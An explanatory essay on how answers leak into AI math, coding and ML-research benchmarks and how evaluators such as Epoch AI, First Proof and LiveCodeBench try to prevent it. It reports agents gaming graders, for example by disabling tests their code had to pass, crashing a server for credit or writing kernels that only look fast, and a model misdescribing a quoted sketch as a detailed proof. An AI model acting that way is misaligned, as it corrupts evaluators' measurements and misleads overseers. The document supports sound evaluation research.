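# What contamination-resistant math and coding benchmarks teach about evaluating AI on machine learning research

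## How answers leak into evaluations, and how ML research tasks differ from exam problems

A benchmark is a set of problems and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models and to track how their abilities change over time. Most mathematics and programming benchmarks consist of exam or contest problems, because a program can check the answers. But language models are trained on text from the web, which includes many exam problems and their solutions. When a model gives the right answer, it may have solved the problem, or its training data may have included the solution.

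Researchers call the second case contamination. Evaluators of research ability need a broad definition: contamination occurs when information about an answer reaches a model by a route other than the ability being tested and raises its score. Many papers use a narrower definition. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), for instance, counts benchmark examples in training data, along with paraphrases, translations and discussions of them. That works well enough for a model that answers from memory, but it doesn't cover agents, which can look up answers during the test. An agent is a language model working in a loop with tools such as a shell, files and sometimes the web. Evaluations of machine learning (ML) research have to use agents because they give the model a research goal and hours or days to run experiments.

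An evaluator cannot tell from a score alone whether contamination has occurred. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of two students who both score 92 percent on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. Contamination is even harder to detect with a language model because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data.

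Statistical tests for contamination can miss it in reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked ten such tests by deliberately training models on half the questions from each of several benchmarks, with worked answers, and then trying to tell the seen half from the unseen half. Some of the tests worked at first, but after a further round of reinforcement learning (training by reward), the traces of contamination faded while the scores stayed inflated. When the contamination came as the last step in training an already strong reasoning model, most of the tests did about as well as guessing. A clean result from a detector is therefore weak evidence that a score is clean, so evaluators have to rely mostly on how they build the benchmark.

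### Five routes for a leak

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five routes by the countermeasure that each defeats. In four of them, the model receives information during training about the problem itself, its source material, a later event that settled the answer, or the general pattern the problem follows. The fifth covers any information that arrives during the evaluation run.

| Route | Example | Remedy |
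|---|---|---|
| The problem itself ("direct") | A contest problem and its solution sit on a web page that went into the training data | Keep the problems private and remove copies from training data |
| The source of the problem ("derivative") | A secret medical quiz draws on published case reports, which the model has read | Track where problems come from, and write ones that no single document answers |
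| An outcome since resolved ("temporal") | The task is to predict which gene causes a disease, and the training data include the discovery | Use questions still open at the training cutoff, the date after which the training data hold little or nothing |
| A familiar pattern ("distributional") | A new word problem follows a template that the model has seen thousands of times | Change names, numbers or irrelevant details and compare the scores |
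| An answer acquired during the run | An agent with a bug to fix finds the repair in the project's version history | Clean the test environment, cut off the network and read the logs |

The first two routes can be hard to tell apart, so Angulo and colleagues ask whether keeping the problem secret would have prevented the exposure. A translated or reworded copy counts as the problem itself, even though a filter that looks for matching words will miss it. The case reports behind the medical quiz were public before anyone wrote the quiz, so keeping the quiz secret would not have helped.

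Their central claim is that a private test set closes only the first route. Suppose an evaluator takes a published ML paper, removes the paper's method from the code, asks agents to improve on what is left, and never releases the task. A model can't have trained on the task, but it may well have trained on the paper. If the evaluator started from an open question instead, a later paper may have answered it before the model's training ended. The task may also resemble hundreds of public tutorials, and an agent with web access can search for the paper during the run. The claim is perhaps a little too strong for that last route, since an agent cannot download a test set that isn't on any server it can reach. But the agent can still find the material the test set was based on, which in ML research often contains most of the answer.

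Experimental evidence indicates that held-back problems can still contain patterns a model has seen in training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) searched the training data of Olmo, a family of language models, for "semantic duplicates", which have the same content as a test problem in different words. They found duplicates of 76 percent of a test set from the programming contest site Codeforces and of every problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. When they trained models on duplicates of some of a benchmark's problems, accuracy on its other problems also rose, by 10 to 11 percentage points at realistic rates of duplication, though the size of the effect varied between benchmarks. Most of the gain did not carry over to similar benchmarks, so the models had improved at the benchmark without improving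 much at the underlying skill. A held-out set (problems kept from developers for comparison) drawn from the same benchmark would not have revealed this.

A benchmark's designers can check the first four routes when they release it, but only the people who ran an evaluation can know whether the fifth occurred. Whether an agent found an answer depends on that agent, its tools and its network access that day. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this contamination: searches that return only pages naming the benchmark, searches that return the passage behind a question, and searches that return the answer itself.

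This five-way scheme rests mainly on argument. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders apply it to 41 documents, including developers' reports on their own models and papers introducing benchmarks, and the two agreed only modestly. Many of their disagreements over the fifth route were about whether it applied to a given evaluation at all. That question hardly arises for ML research agents, which always have access to files and tools. For people reading scores, it matters more that none of the 38 documents in the final count addressed all five routes.

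### Leaked answers and gamed graders

Some inflated scores involve no leak. In grader gaming, an agent exploits a flaw in the grader, the program or person that turns a submission into a score. Angulo and colleagues distinguish leaks from grader gaming by whether the agent's action changed the information it has about the answer or how the grader treats an answer already fixed.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found both contamination and gaming in the logs of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software, some agents contaminated the test by looking up newer versions of the code, and others gamed it by disabling the checks that their own code had to pass. Successful cases made up only 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the logs, though both figures are lower bounds. On an internal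 benchmark where the task was to exploit a specific security flaw, agents got credit by simply crashing the server in 4.8 percent of logs. NIST, the center's parent institute, explains in its background to these findings that violating the evaluator's intent damages the measurement whether or not the model understood that intent.

ML research is easy to game because so much of it consists of improving a metric. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that times a GPU kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) by itself on one fixed input. An agent can write a kernel that looks fast under those conditions but is useless in practice. Keeping the benchmark secret would not fix this. The remedy is a better measurement, so the paper also times each kernel inside a real training run.

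### What an ML research task looks like

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a program that trains an image classifier to 70 percent accuracy. The agent has 24 hours on one GPU to raise the accuracy as far as it can. It reads the code, tries another network design, watches the training, changes the learning rate, trains again, and submits a model. The grader then measures the model's accuracy on images the agent has never had access to.

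*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) defines a task in general by the same parts: starting code, a description of the goal and a grader, usually with a budget of time and money. *MLS-Bench* (2026) adds requirements meant to make the result trustworthy, including at least three strong human baselines per task and at least three settings in which the improvement has to hold up. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) includes a real task similar to the classifier example. Its seven agents had 120 minutes on one GPU to improve a program that sorted small images into 200 classes with 34 percent accuracy, and their average accuracies ranged from 56 to 69 percent.

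ML research tasks take longer than contest problems. A contest problem takes a strong student minutes or perhaps a few hours, and a model can often answer it in one response. Kampa and colleagues' tasks take 40 to 120 minutes, which is short for the field. AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks described in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), allows 24 hours on one GPU, and a full run on the 18 tasks of *FML-bench* (2026) takes a few days per task. Longer runs give a model more chances to come across something that reveals the answer.

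The kind of answer differs too. A contest answer is right or wrong, whereas the classifier ends up at 74 percent or 81 percent and nobody knows the highest possible value, so the evaluator needs a human reference solution to measure against. The choice of scale matters a good deal. AIRS-Bench anchors its scale at the worst score of any agent and the best published score, after transforming each score *s* as −log₁₀|*s* − *s*_opt|, where *s*_opt is the theoretical best. For accuracy, this means that going from 90 to 99 percent counts as much as going from 99 to 99.9. ResearchGym divides the agent's score by that of the published method. On its task about continual learning (teaching a network new classes without losing the old ones), the best of three runs scored 0.94, close to the published method, even though its accuracy of 80.4 percent was below the 86.8 percent of the baseline in the agent's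 own starting code.

Graded answers also change how much a leak helps. Someone who learns the answer to a contest problem needs nothing else, but someone who learns which method works best for a classifier still has to write it, debug it and train it in time. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested this by giving their agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025), a short description of the idea behind each withheld method. Even with the hint, the agent matched the published result on none of the five tasks, and they concluded that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than having them. The hint did help on one task, splitting materials-science text into units, where the agent scored 0.83 relative to the published method, against 0.49 in its best run without the hint. An agent that is better at carrying out ideas would presumably gain more from a leaked one, so this protection should weaken as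 models improve.

Evaluators rely heavily on published work for the goals, code and reference solutions of ML research tasks. ResearchGym takes its five tasks from award-winning 2025 conference papers, AIRS-Bench draws on papers that held the best known results, and FML-bench starts each task from an established public codebase. A contest author can write a new problem over a weekend, but someone who invents a research task from nothing must also do the research to produce a reference solution.

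That dependence, together with the computing bill, keeps the number of tasks small. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers, filtered them down to 90 by machine, and kept five after checking by hand. MLS-Bench, with 140 tasks, shows that larger collections are possible, but running many agents on it several times is expensive. With so few tasks, one leak can move the average, and the usual checks are less able to detect it. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, compared results on papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. It found no strong sign of contamination, but the paper calls the analysis coarse, partly because each category held few tasks.

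A contest problem can be solved from its statement alone, so an evaluator can turn off network access without removing anything the model needs. Research normally involves downloading datasets, pretrained models and software, and reading papers. Kampa and colleagues block all of this, except for pretrained models in one of seven tasks. ResearchGym allows web search but limits it by date and blocks 160 addresses connected with the source papers. Filtered search is closer to how researchers work, though less safe than blocking access entirely.

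Finally, the scores are noisy. Training a neural network involves random numbers, so the same code gives slightly different accuracy each time, and an agent's decisions vary far more. On ResearchGym's continual-learning task, the three runs averaged 31 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 37 points. Across all 15 runs of the main experiment, the agent beat the supplied baseline once, and that run also beat the published method. Fifteen runs are too few to tell whether that result came from skill, luck or a leak. Small differences mean little even with steadier agents. On the image task of Kampa and colleagues, the two best agents finished less than one point apart, while each varied by about two points from run to run. Noise can also mislead the agent. *AIRA_2* (2026), which let a research agent work for 72 hours per task, attributes a stall in late progress to lucky results on the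 agent's own validation data, which made poor ideas look good.

### When recall is part of the skill

In the classifier example, the agent might raise accuracy to 80 percent by adding a better network design and averaging the weights of several training stages, both techniques from papers in its training data. Whether this is contamination depends on what the evaluator says the score shows. According to Angulo and colleagues, earlier access to information becomes contamination only when it lets a model reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability. The 80 percent is valid evidence that the agent can do the work of a competent ML engineer, because knowing the literature is part of that job, but it is no evidence that the agent can invent methods.

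Existing benchmarks differ on whether recall is a problem. Kampa and colleagues want to measure the ML knowledge a model already has, so they want it to recall standard methods. ResearchGym withholds a method and asks for new hypotheses, so an agent that remembered the withheld paper would invalidate the result. However, a familiar idea in a ResearchGym run is not necessarily a leak. In more than 20 runs on the continual-learning task, agents kept proposing the same known approach under different names, combining small add-on weights with a penalty for changing weights that earlier classes rely on. This showed a lack of originality, but it was not the withheld method, and none of the three main runs beat the baseline.

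Some of what an agent knows is hard to classify as either general knowledge or a remembered answer. An agent may recall the exact learning rate and training schedule tuned for this very dataset. A human expert might know them too, but those settings won't help on the next dataset, so the score would overstate the agent's skill even at engineering. A reasonable test is whether the same knowledge would help on a comparable task that nobody has published on. The results of Kampa and colleagues are somewhat ambiguous by that test, because all seven of their tasks use well-known public datasets. They observe that agents often did better on common kinds of task, such as classifying text and images, than on rarer ones, and they take this as a sign that agents rely on memorized patterns.

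Designers of math and coding benchmarks have tried five ways to prevent models from scoring well by recalling answers. FrontierMath uses new, unpublished problems in advanced mathematics. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems that appeared after a model's training cutoff. GSM-Symbolic turns known school word problems into templates and changes the names and numbers. ARC-AGI keeps a set of test puzzles private and limits how much developers can learn from their scores on it. The most recent approach is to use unsolved problems, which have no answer to leak when the test is set.

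## Writing new problems and keeping them unpublished

The most direct defense against recall is to write new problems and show them to as few people as possible. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, is the best-known attempt. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, leading models scored above 90 percent on older tests such as GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (contest problems). None of the six models Epoch tested solved more than 2 percent of FrontierMath.

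### How Epoch AI built FrontierMath

Every problem in *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) had to be new and unpublished. More than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medalists and people who set questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, wrote the first few hundred. A typical problem would take a specialist hours or days. The base set, Tiers 1–3, grew to 300 problems. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, which has 50 harder problems, each of which can take experts weeks.

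Each answer is a whole number or another exact object, such as a matrix or a formula, so a program can compare it with the known answer. The model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short function that returns its answer. Nobody has to read the reasoning, so Epoch can run hundreds of problems on each new model with little human work.

However, a model can sometimes guess a short answer without doing the mathematics, for example when the answer is probably 0, 1 or 2. Epoch therefore asked for "guessproof" problems, with answers so large or complicated that a solver who skipped the work would have less than a 1 percent chance of being right. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's notes on the benchmark's first version, gives the example of a public problem that, as originally worded, had the answer 281718171540. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for guessability,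 correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

Short answers also make a leak more damaging, since a model that has seen a FrontierMath problem with its twelve-digit answer can repeat the number without solving the problem. Epoch has published only 12 problems as samples and keeps the rest private.

Problems like these are expensive. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) set aside $260,000 for contributors to *SOOHAK*, a similar collection, and paid between $36 and $3,623 for each question they accepted. A problem for their hardest set often took its author a day or more. Contributors also signed nondisclosure agreements, and at most two reviewers could see a problem before its author agreed to include it.

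### Who has seen the problems

Keeping a problem off the web is not enough if the developer of a tested model has a copy. FrontierMath is an awkward case because OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems in its base set and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms. OpenAI has all the problem statements and most of the solutions, and Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results. It withholds about 50 solutions from OpenAI so that it can run an independent check.

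Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was paying. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the sponsorship and did not get it until the benchmark was already public and OpenAI was about to announce its o3 model. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have told contributors more and done so more systematically.

For Tier 4, Epoch withholds from OpenAI both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems. For Tiers 1–3, it withholds only solutions, so OpenAI could in principle pay mathematicians to work out the missing ones. OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't mean it trained a model on them, but outsiders can't check directly.

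They can check indirectly, by comparing a model's scores on exposed and held-out problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* includes this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The counts in brackets below are approximations calculated from the percentages.

| Set | What OpenAI has | What Epoch holds out | Score on exposed problems | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
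| Tiers 1–3 (290 private problems) | All statements, 237 solutions | 53 solutions | 52% (123 of 237) | 42% (22 of 53) |
| Tier 4 (48 private problems) | 28 statements and solutions | 20 statements and solutions | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) |

If exposure had inflated the scores, the model should have done better on the exposed problems. It scored ten points higher on them in Tiers 1–3 but thirty points lower in Tier 4. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant. This may seem surprising for a thirty-point gap, so the Tier 4 calculation is worth doing in full.

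Fisher's exact test is suited to small counts like these. The model solved 18 of the 48 problems. Suppose that exposure made no difference and that the 18 successes fell at random among the 48. The probability that exactly *k* of them fell among the 20 held-out problems is then

P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × C(28, 18 − *k*) / C(48, 18),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. On average 7.5 successes would fall there, and the model had 11. Adding up P(*k*) for 11 or more gives about 0.035. A two-sided test also counts the results in the other direction that are at least as unlikely, which here means four or fewer, and these add about 0.033. The total is *p* ≈ 0.07. In other words, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in fifteen, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

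The gap on Tiers 1–3 is even weaker evidence. With groups of 237 and 53 problems, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, so a ten-point gap is unremarkable.

Neither result rules out a leak, because groups this small can reveal only a very large one. If the model had solved 8 of the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems (40 percent), it would have needed to solve 20 of the 28 exposed ones (71 percent) for Fisher's test to give a *p*-value below 0.05. A leak that raised the score on the exposed problems by 15 percentage points would probably have gone unnoticed. The comparison also assumes that the exposed and held-out problems are equally hard. The scores predate a correction in which Epoch changed or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, and a few changed grades among the 48 could easily move *p* to either side of 0.05.

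Still, the limited evidence on Tier 4 suggests there was no leak. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight of the private problems at least once across two runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of the eight were held out, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

### What secrecy did not prevent

One of GPT-5.4 Pro's correct answers on Tier 4 was to a problem that every earlier model had failed. Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggests that the model found a 2011 preprint, which let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint. Epoch allows web search on Tier 4 because the problems are private and looking up papers is a normal part of mathematics. But the solution is weaker evidence than it seemed of the model's ability to devise an argument. Keeping a problem secret doesn't prevent a model from using helpful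 papers that are already public, and even an expert author may not know all of them.

Writers of new problems have noticed the same thing. Some contributors whom Son and colleagues interviewed built their problems from specialized research papers. One said that in an earlier project in 2025, a single paper could sometimes supply a hard problem. As models got better at searching, this worked less well, and contributors increasingly had to combine ideas from several papers.

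Errors were a bigger problem. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random subsample of problems reviewed again and found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4, which leaves 338 in all. The two error rates may cover slightly different kinds of flaw, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from 5 to 42 percent. Reviewers presumably missed errors because they couldn't redo, in a few hours, all the work behind a problem that took days to write.

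Errors in a private benchmark are easy to mistake for difficulty. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to the notes in its older version. In one, the grader had mishandled correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it after Epoch fixed it. With 48 problems, each is worth about two points, often as much as the gap between two leading models. Errors can also lower the highest possible score. If half of the flawed problems had a wrong answer on file, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored about 79 percent.

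Secrecy also did not keep Tier 4 difficult. The best model scored about 5 percent when the tier came out in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set, or 40 of its 41 private problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, because the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

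Some of that rise came from the correction, since the first and last scores are from different versions of the test. But the 19 problems that Epoch changed or removed made up 38 percent of the tier. Even if no model could have scored on any of them before, the correction would account for fewer than 40 of the roughly 93 points.

The problems OpenAI has could not account for the final score either. Epoch removed only seven problems from the tier, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out ones must remain, and GPT-6 Astra missed at most one problem. If Epoch still withholds the same problems, the model solved at least 12 that Epoch had never given to OpenAI. Most likely, the models became much better at this kind of mathematics. An evaluator who spends heavily on secret problems should therefore expect to replace them, possibly within a year or two, even if none of them leaks. Epoch's collections of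 unsolved problems, FrontierMath Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős, leave more room for scores to rise.

### Borrowing problems from unpublished research

Benchmarks that require a short, exact answer leave out most mathematical research, which ends in a proof. First Proof, a project led by academic mathematicians, tests proofs instead. Its contributors supply questions that arose in their own research and that they have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *First Proof* that such questions are the ideal test, because current systems search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether they solved a problem or found its solution.

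The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment with ten questions. The organizers posted encrypted answers, let anyone try the questions for about a week, and then released the answers. Even the contributors did not know everything that was already public. One of them had earlier put a short sketch of his proof on his homepage, and the answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simply quoted it and wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof. On another question, a model produced a better solution than the contributor's. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an older paper that the model had not cited.

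*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers tightened the rules for the second batch. Contributors agreed to discuss their problems with AI systems only under zero data retention, meaning that the provider keeps no copy of the exchange. Under this arrangement, they tested the candidate problems on several leading models. Two candidates were dropped, one because a model immediately reduced it to a result in the literature, and the other because a model's search found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. The organizers then ran four AI systems themselves, each for up to 24 hours without human help. Screening candidate problems on models beforehand is inexpensive, and any evaluator with an unpublished problem could do it.

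But the trial run also affects what the scores mean. No model in it solved any of the ten problems on the final list, so the list leaned toward problems that current models find hard. A score on it doesn't estimate how often a model could prove a typical research lemma. Son and colleagues went further. For their hardest set, they accepted problems from their main contributors only if several large open models had failed to solve them, which partly explains those models' low scores on the set.

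The second batch also included a clear case of a new problem with a familiar solution. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, had recently proved an almost 50-year-old conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be. For First Proof, he wrote a variant to which his published theorem did not directly apply. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't know it might need years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Two of the solutions did not cite his paper, and one of these followed it line by line in places and used the same labels.

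This is what Angulo and colleagues call the "derivative" route, because the problem was secret but its source was public. The systems did real work in translating the proof to a different setting, and Schwartz had foreseen that they might. But the result is not evidence that AI could settle a 50-year-old question.

### The cost of expert grading

Proofs need human graders, who are scarce. For the second batch, First Proof recruited 30 experts and assigned two or three to each of 39 solutions, without telling them which system had written each one. The experts did most of the grading at a two-day meeting at Harvard, which comes to about 60 expert-days, or one and a half per solution. By comparison, running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems cost $117, and the other three systems cost between about $1,000 and $4,800 each.

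An evaluator probably can't skip this step. OpenAI (2026) published its own attempts at the first batch and initially believed its proof for the second problem was probably correct. After the official commentary and further analysis by outsiders, it concluded that the proof was wrong. If a developer with access to expert advice can misjudge its own model's proof, a quick reading by a non-specialist is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

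Seven problems in the second batch were each solved by at least one system, meaning that the editors asked for minor revisions at most. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six. It is a program from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that calls several commercial models. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems on which the two systems can be compared, for about $12 per problem.

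In the third batch, in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and a direct query to GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). Each problem was solved by at least one system. This time the organizers gave wrong proofs negative scores, so a system did better to submit nothing than to waste a referee's time. They also scored attribution separately from correctness, which deals with cases like the Möbius band more directly than secrecy can. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. The problems and the scoring both changed between batches, so the rise in results is not a clean trend, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling them. Three of the five systems in the third batch had web search switched on (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026), so a comparison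 between systems partly reflects their tools.

First Proof publishes the problems, solutions and referee reports after each batch. This lets anyone check the grading, but the problems no longer count as unseen. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the second batch's proofs and referee reports to test AI proof-checkers that could search the web. This required blocking GitHub and the First Proof website, then reviewing the list of sites the checkers had visited.

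### Testing ML agents on unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach in machine learning, called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's own authors grade the agent's attempt as if reviewing it for a conference. Since they have spent months on the question, they can judge in detail whether the agent made progress.

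The study covered two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading ML conference. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's "persona", its stable habits of behavior, into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was about building an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, becomes less accurate because new data differ from the examples it was given. The alarm had to exploit something specific to this type of model. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions for the agents, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought sufficient.

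The agent in both main runs was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 working through OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a model tools and lets it run for days. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, rented GPUs and full web access. It could also get feedback on its drafts from a second copy of the model and three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to those the human authors had started from. They then tested them on small datasets, often synthetic or hand-picked, and abandoned the hypotheses too soon. In the tabular project, the agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours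 left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy."

AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the projects. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the tabular project with a different model and agent program, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. That agent found a real dataset and spent its whole budget in just over two days, but it too ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new.

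Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. The reviewers were also coauthors of the study. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected the design. The agents could not report failure without writing a paper, which may have pushed the tabular agent toward its negative result. The team had also run pilots on the same two questions and then adjusted the agent program, which would tend to help the agents, though it made only changes that would apply to any ML project.

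Even so, the rejections don't look close. The outside AI reviews were also mostly unfavorable, and some of the faults, such as running over the page limit, aren't matters of taste. The result is reasonable evidence that these agents could not do this kind of research in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence of how often agents would fail across ML research as a whole.

Contamination was also less of a concern for this result than it would have been for a success. A leak raises scores, so it cannot explain two rejections. If the agents had written excellent papers, readers would have needed to know whether the agents had seen the ideas elsewhere, and keeping the questions secret would have mattered much more.

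### What carries over to ML research

The main benefit of the method also applies to machine learning research. Until a paper is public, an agent cannot have trained on its findings or look them up online. ResearchGym lacks this protection because it takes its tasks from published papers.

But in ML this protection doesn't last. FrontierMath uses problems written for the benchmark, which didn't need to be published. ML researchers want to publish their papers, usually within months, and the persona paper was public by the time Kirgis and colleagues released their study. An evaluator who borrows questions from unpublished papers has to test every model of interest before the papers come out or find new papers for each round.

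Running the test also exposes the question, because an agent that runs on a commercial model sends its code, data and intermediate results to the provider for days. First Proof could not try its candidate problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because the model was not available with zero data retention. Epoch ran one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek through another company's servers for data security. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also sent drafts to outside reviewing tools. This exposure matters little for a question that will soon be public, but an evaluator who hopes to reuse a question for years would need agreements with every company that receives it.

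Open-ended questions do not have short, checkable answers. The tabular project required a method, a theoretical justification and evidence that the method works, and no program can grade all of that. An evaluator could instead score one number, such as how well the alarm separates harmful changes in the data from harmless ones, but that number can mislead. On synthetic data, the agent's method beat two published detectors with a score of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On real data it scored only 0.60. The question also required the method to use something specific to the type of model, and it did not. On a benchmark built on synthetic data, the method would have counted as an improvement on the state of the art, but the expert gave the paper the lowest possible score.

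When a single number does capture the goal, as accuracy does for an image classifier, a program can grade the work. The task still isn't guessproof, because an agent can get a respectable score by applying a standard recipe without any new idea. Evaluators can come closest to guessproofing it by running the standard recipes first and giving credit only for improvement over the best one. MLS-Bench's three strong human baselines per task partly serve this purpose.

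Hundreds of items would also be too expensive. At Kirgis and colleagues' budget, running a single agent on 48 tasks, the number of private problems in Tier 4, would cost $144,000 in model credit, before paying for GPUs or for experts to read 48 papers. A set that size would still be too small for a useful comparison of exposed and held-out tasks, since Tier 4 could not reveal anything but a very large leak.

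The hardest property to carry over to ML research is that the components of the answer are absent from the literature. FrontierMath did not fully achieve this even with problems written from scratch, as the 2011 preprint showed. In ML it is close to impossible because most new methods combine published parts, such as a loss function, an architecture, and a training trick from a neighboring field. The undisclosed part of an unpublished ML paper is usually which combination works, and an agent with good search may need only a few attempts to find it.

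To address this, evaluators can follow First Proof and test each question beforehand on models with web search, under zero data retention, and discard it if the literature already answers it. They can also use graders who know the field. Nguyen noticed that part of the agent's tabular paper repeated published work, and he marked it down for originality. A program that measured only the alarm's accuracy would have given the borrowed method full credit.

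### Secrecy or outside checking

Showing a problem to more people raises the risk of a leak but also the chance that someone will report an error. Epoch reuses FrontierMath for years and shows outsiders only a few samples, and it took from November 2024 to June 2026 to correct errors in 42 percent of the problems. First Proof instead publishes everything within days of grading, and it needs ten new problems and about 30 referees for each batch. Kirgis and colleagues released reviews from both projects in their study but had to withhold the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the project that was still unpublished, so outsiders can fully check only half of the study.

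When an ML research benchmark is new, errors in its tasks are probably a more urgent problem than leaks. If it has only a handful of tasks, one faulty task can decide which model comes first. An agent that spends a day improving a metric is also more likely than a contest solver to run into a flaw in the grader and benefit from it. If an idea leaks, the agent still has to do most of the implementation, for now.

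For this reason, before the first official run, the evaluator could pay two or three outside engineers, under a nondisclosure agreement, to reproduce the reference solution from the starting code and to try to cheat the grader. Reading the task is not enough, because expert review of every FrontierMath problem still missed errors. The evaluator could then keep the tasks private while they are in use and publish each one, with its logs and grades, after retiring it. If outsiders then find an error, the evaluator can still correct the old scores.

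## Using problems that appeared after the model was trained

A model cannot have memorized a problem that did not exist when its developer collected the training data. Evaluators who use only such problems don't have to keep them secret, so outsiders can check them for errors. Programming contests are a convenient source because they produce new problems every week, and a program can grade the answers. LiveCodeBench, which researchers at UC Berkeley, MIT and Cornell released in 2024, is the best-known benchmark of this kind.

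### How LiveCodeBench works

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from three contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Programs copy each problem's statement from the site, along with any available correct solutions and tests, and record the contest date. The benchmark leaves out problems with images and problems that were probably too hard for even the best models of the time. It also leaves out problems that accept more than one answer, because the grader only compares a program's output with the expected output.

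Jain and colleagues score a model by having it write ten programs for each problem. A program counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's roughly 17 tests. AtCoder publishes its contest tests, but LeetCode does not, so the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write small programs that generate valid test inputs.

If a model's training data end in October 2023, an evaluator scores it only on problems from contests held in November 2023 or later. If the developer has not published this cutoff, the evaluator uses the model's release date. The release date is safer because it comes after the cutoff, but using it excludes some usable problems. To compare two models fairly, the evaluator uses only problems newer than both cutoffs.

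Contests supplied 511 problems between May 2023 and May 2024, or about 40 a month. AtCoder accounted for 267, LeetCode for 235 and Codeforces for 9. Thousands of people enter these contests, so someone is likely to notice an unclear problem statement or a wrong answer. FrontierMath didn't have thousands of people testing its problems, which is probably one reason so many of its errors went unnoticed for so long.

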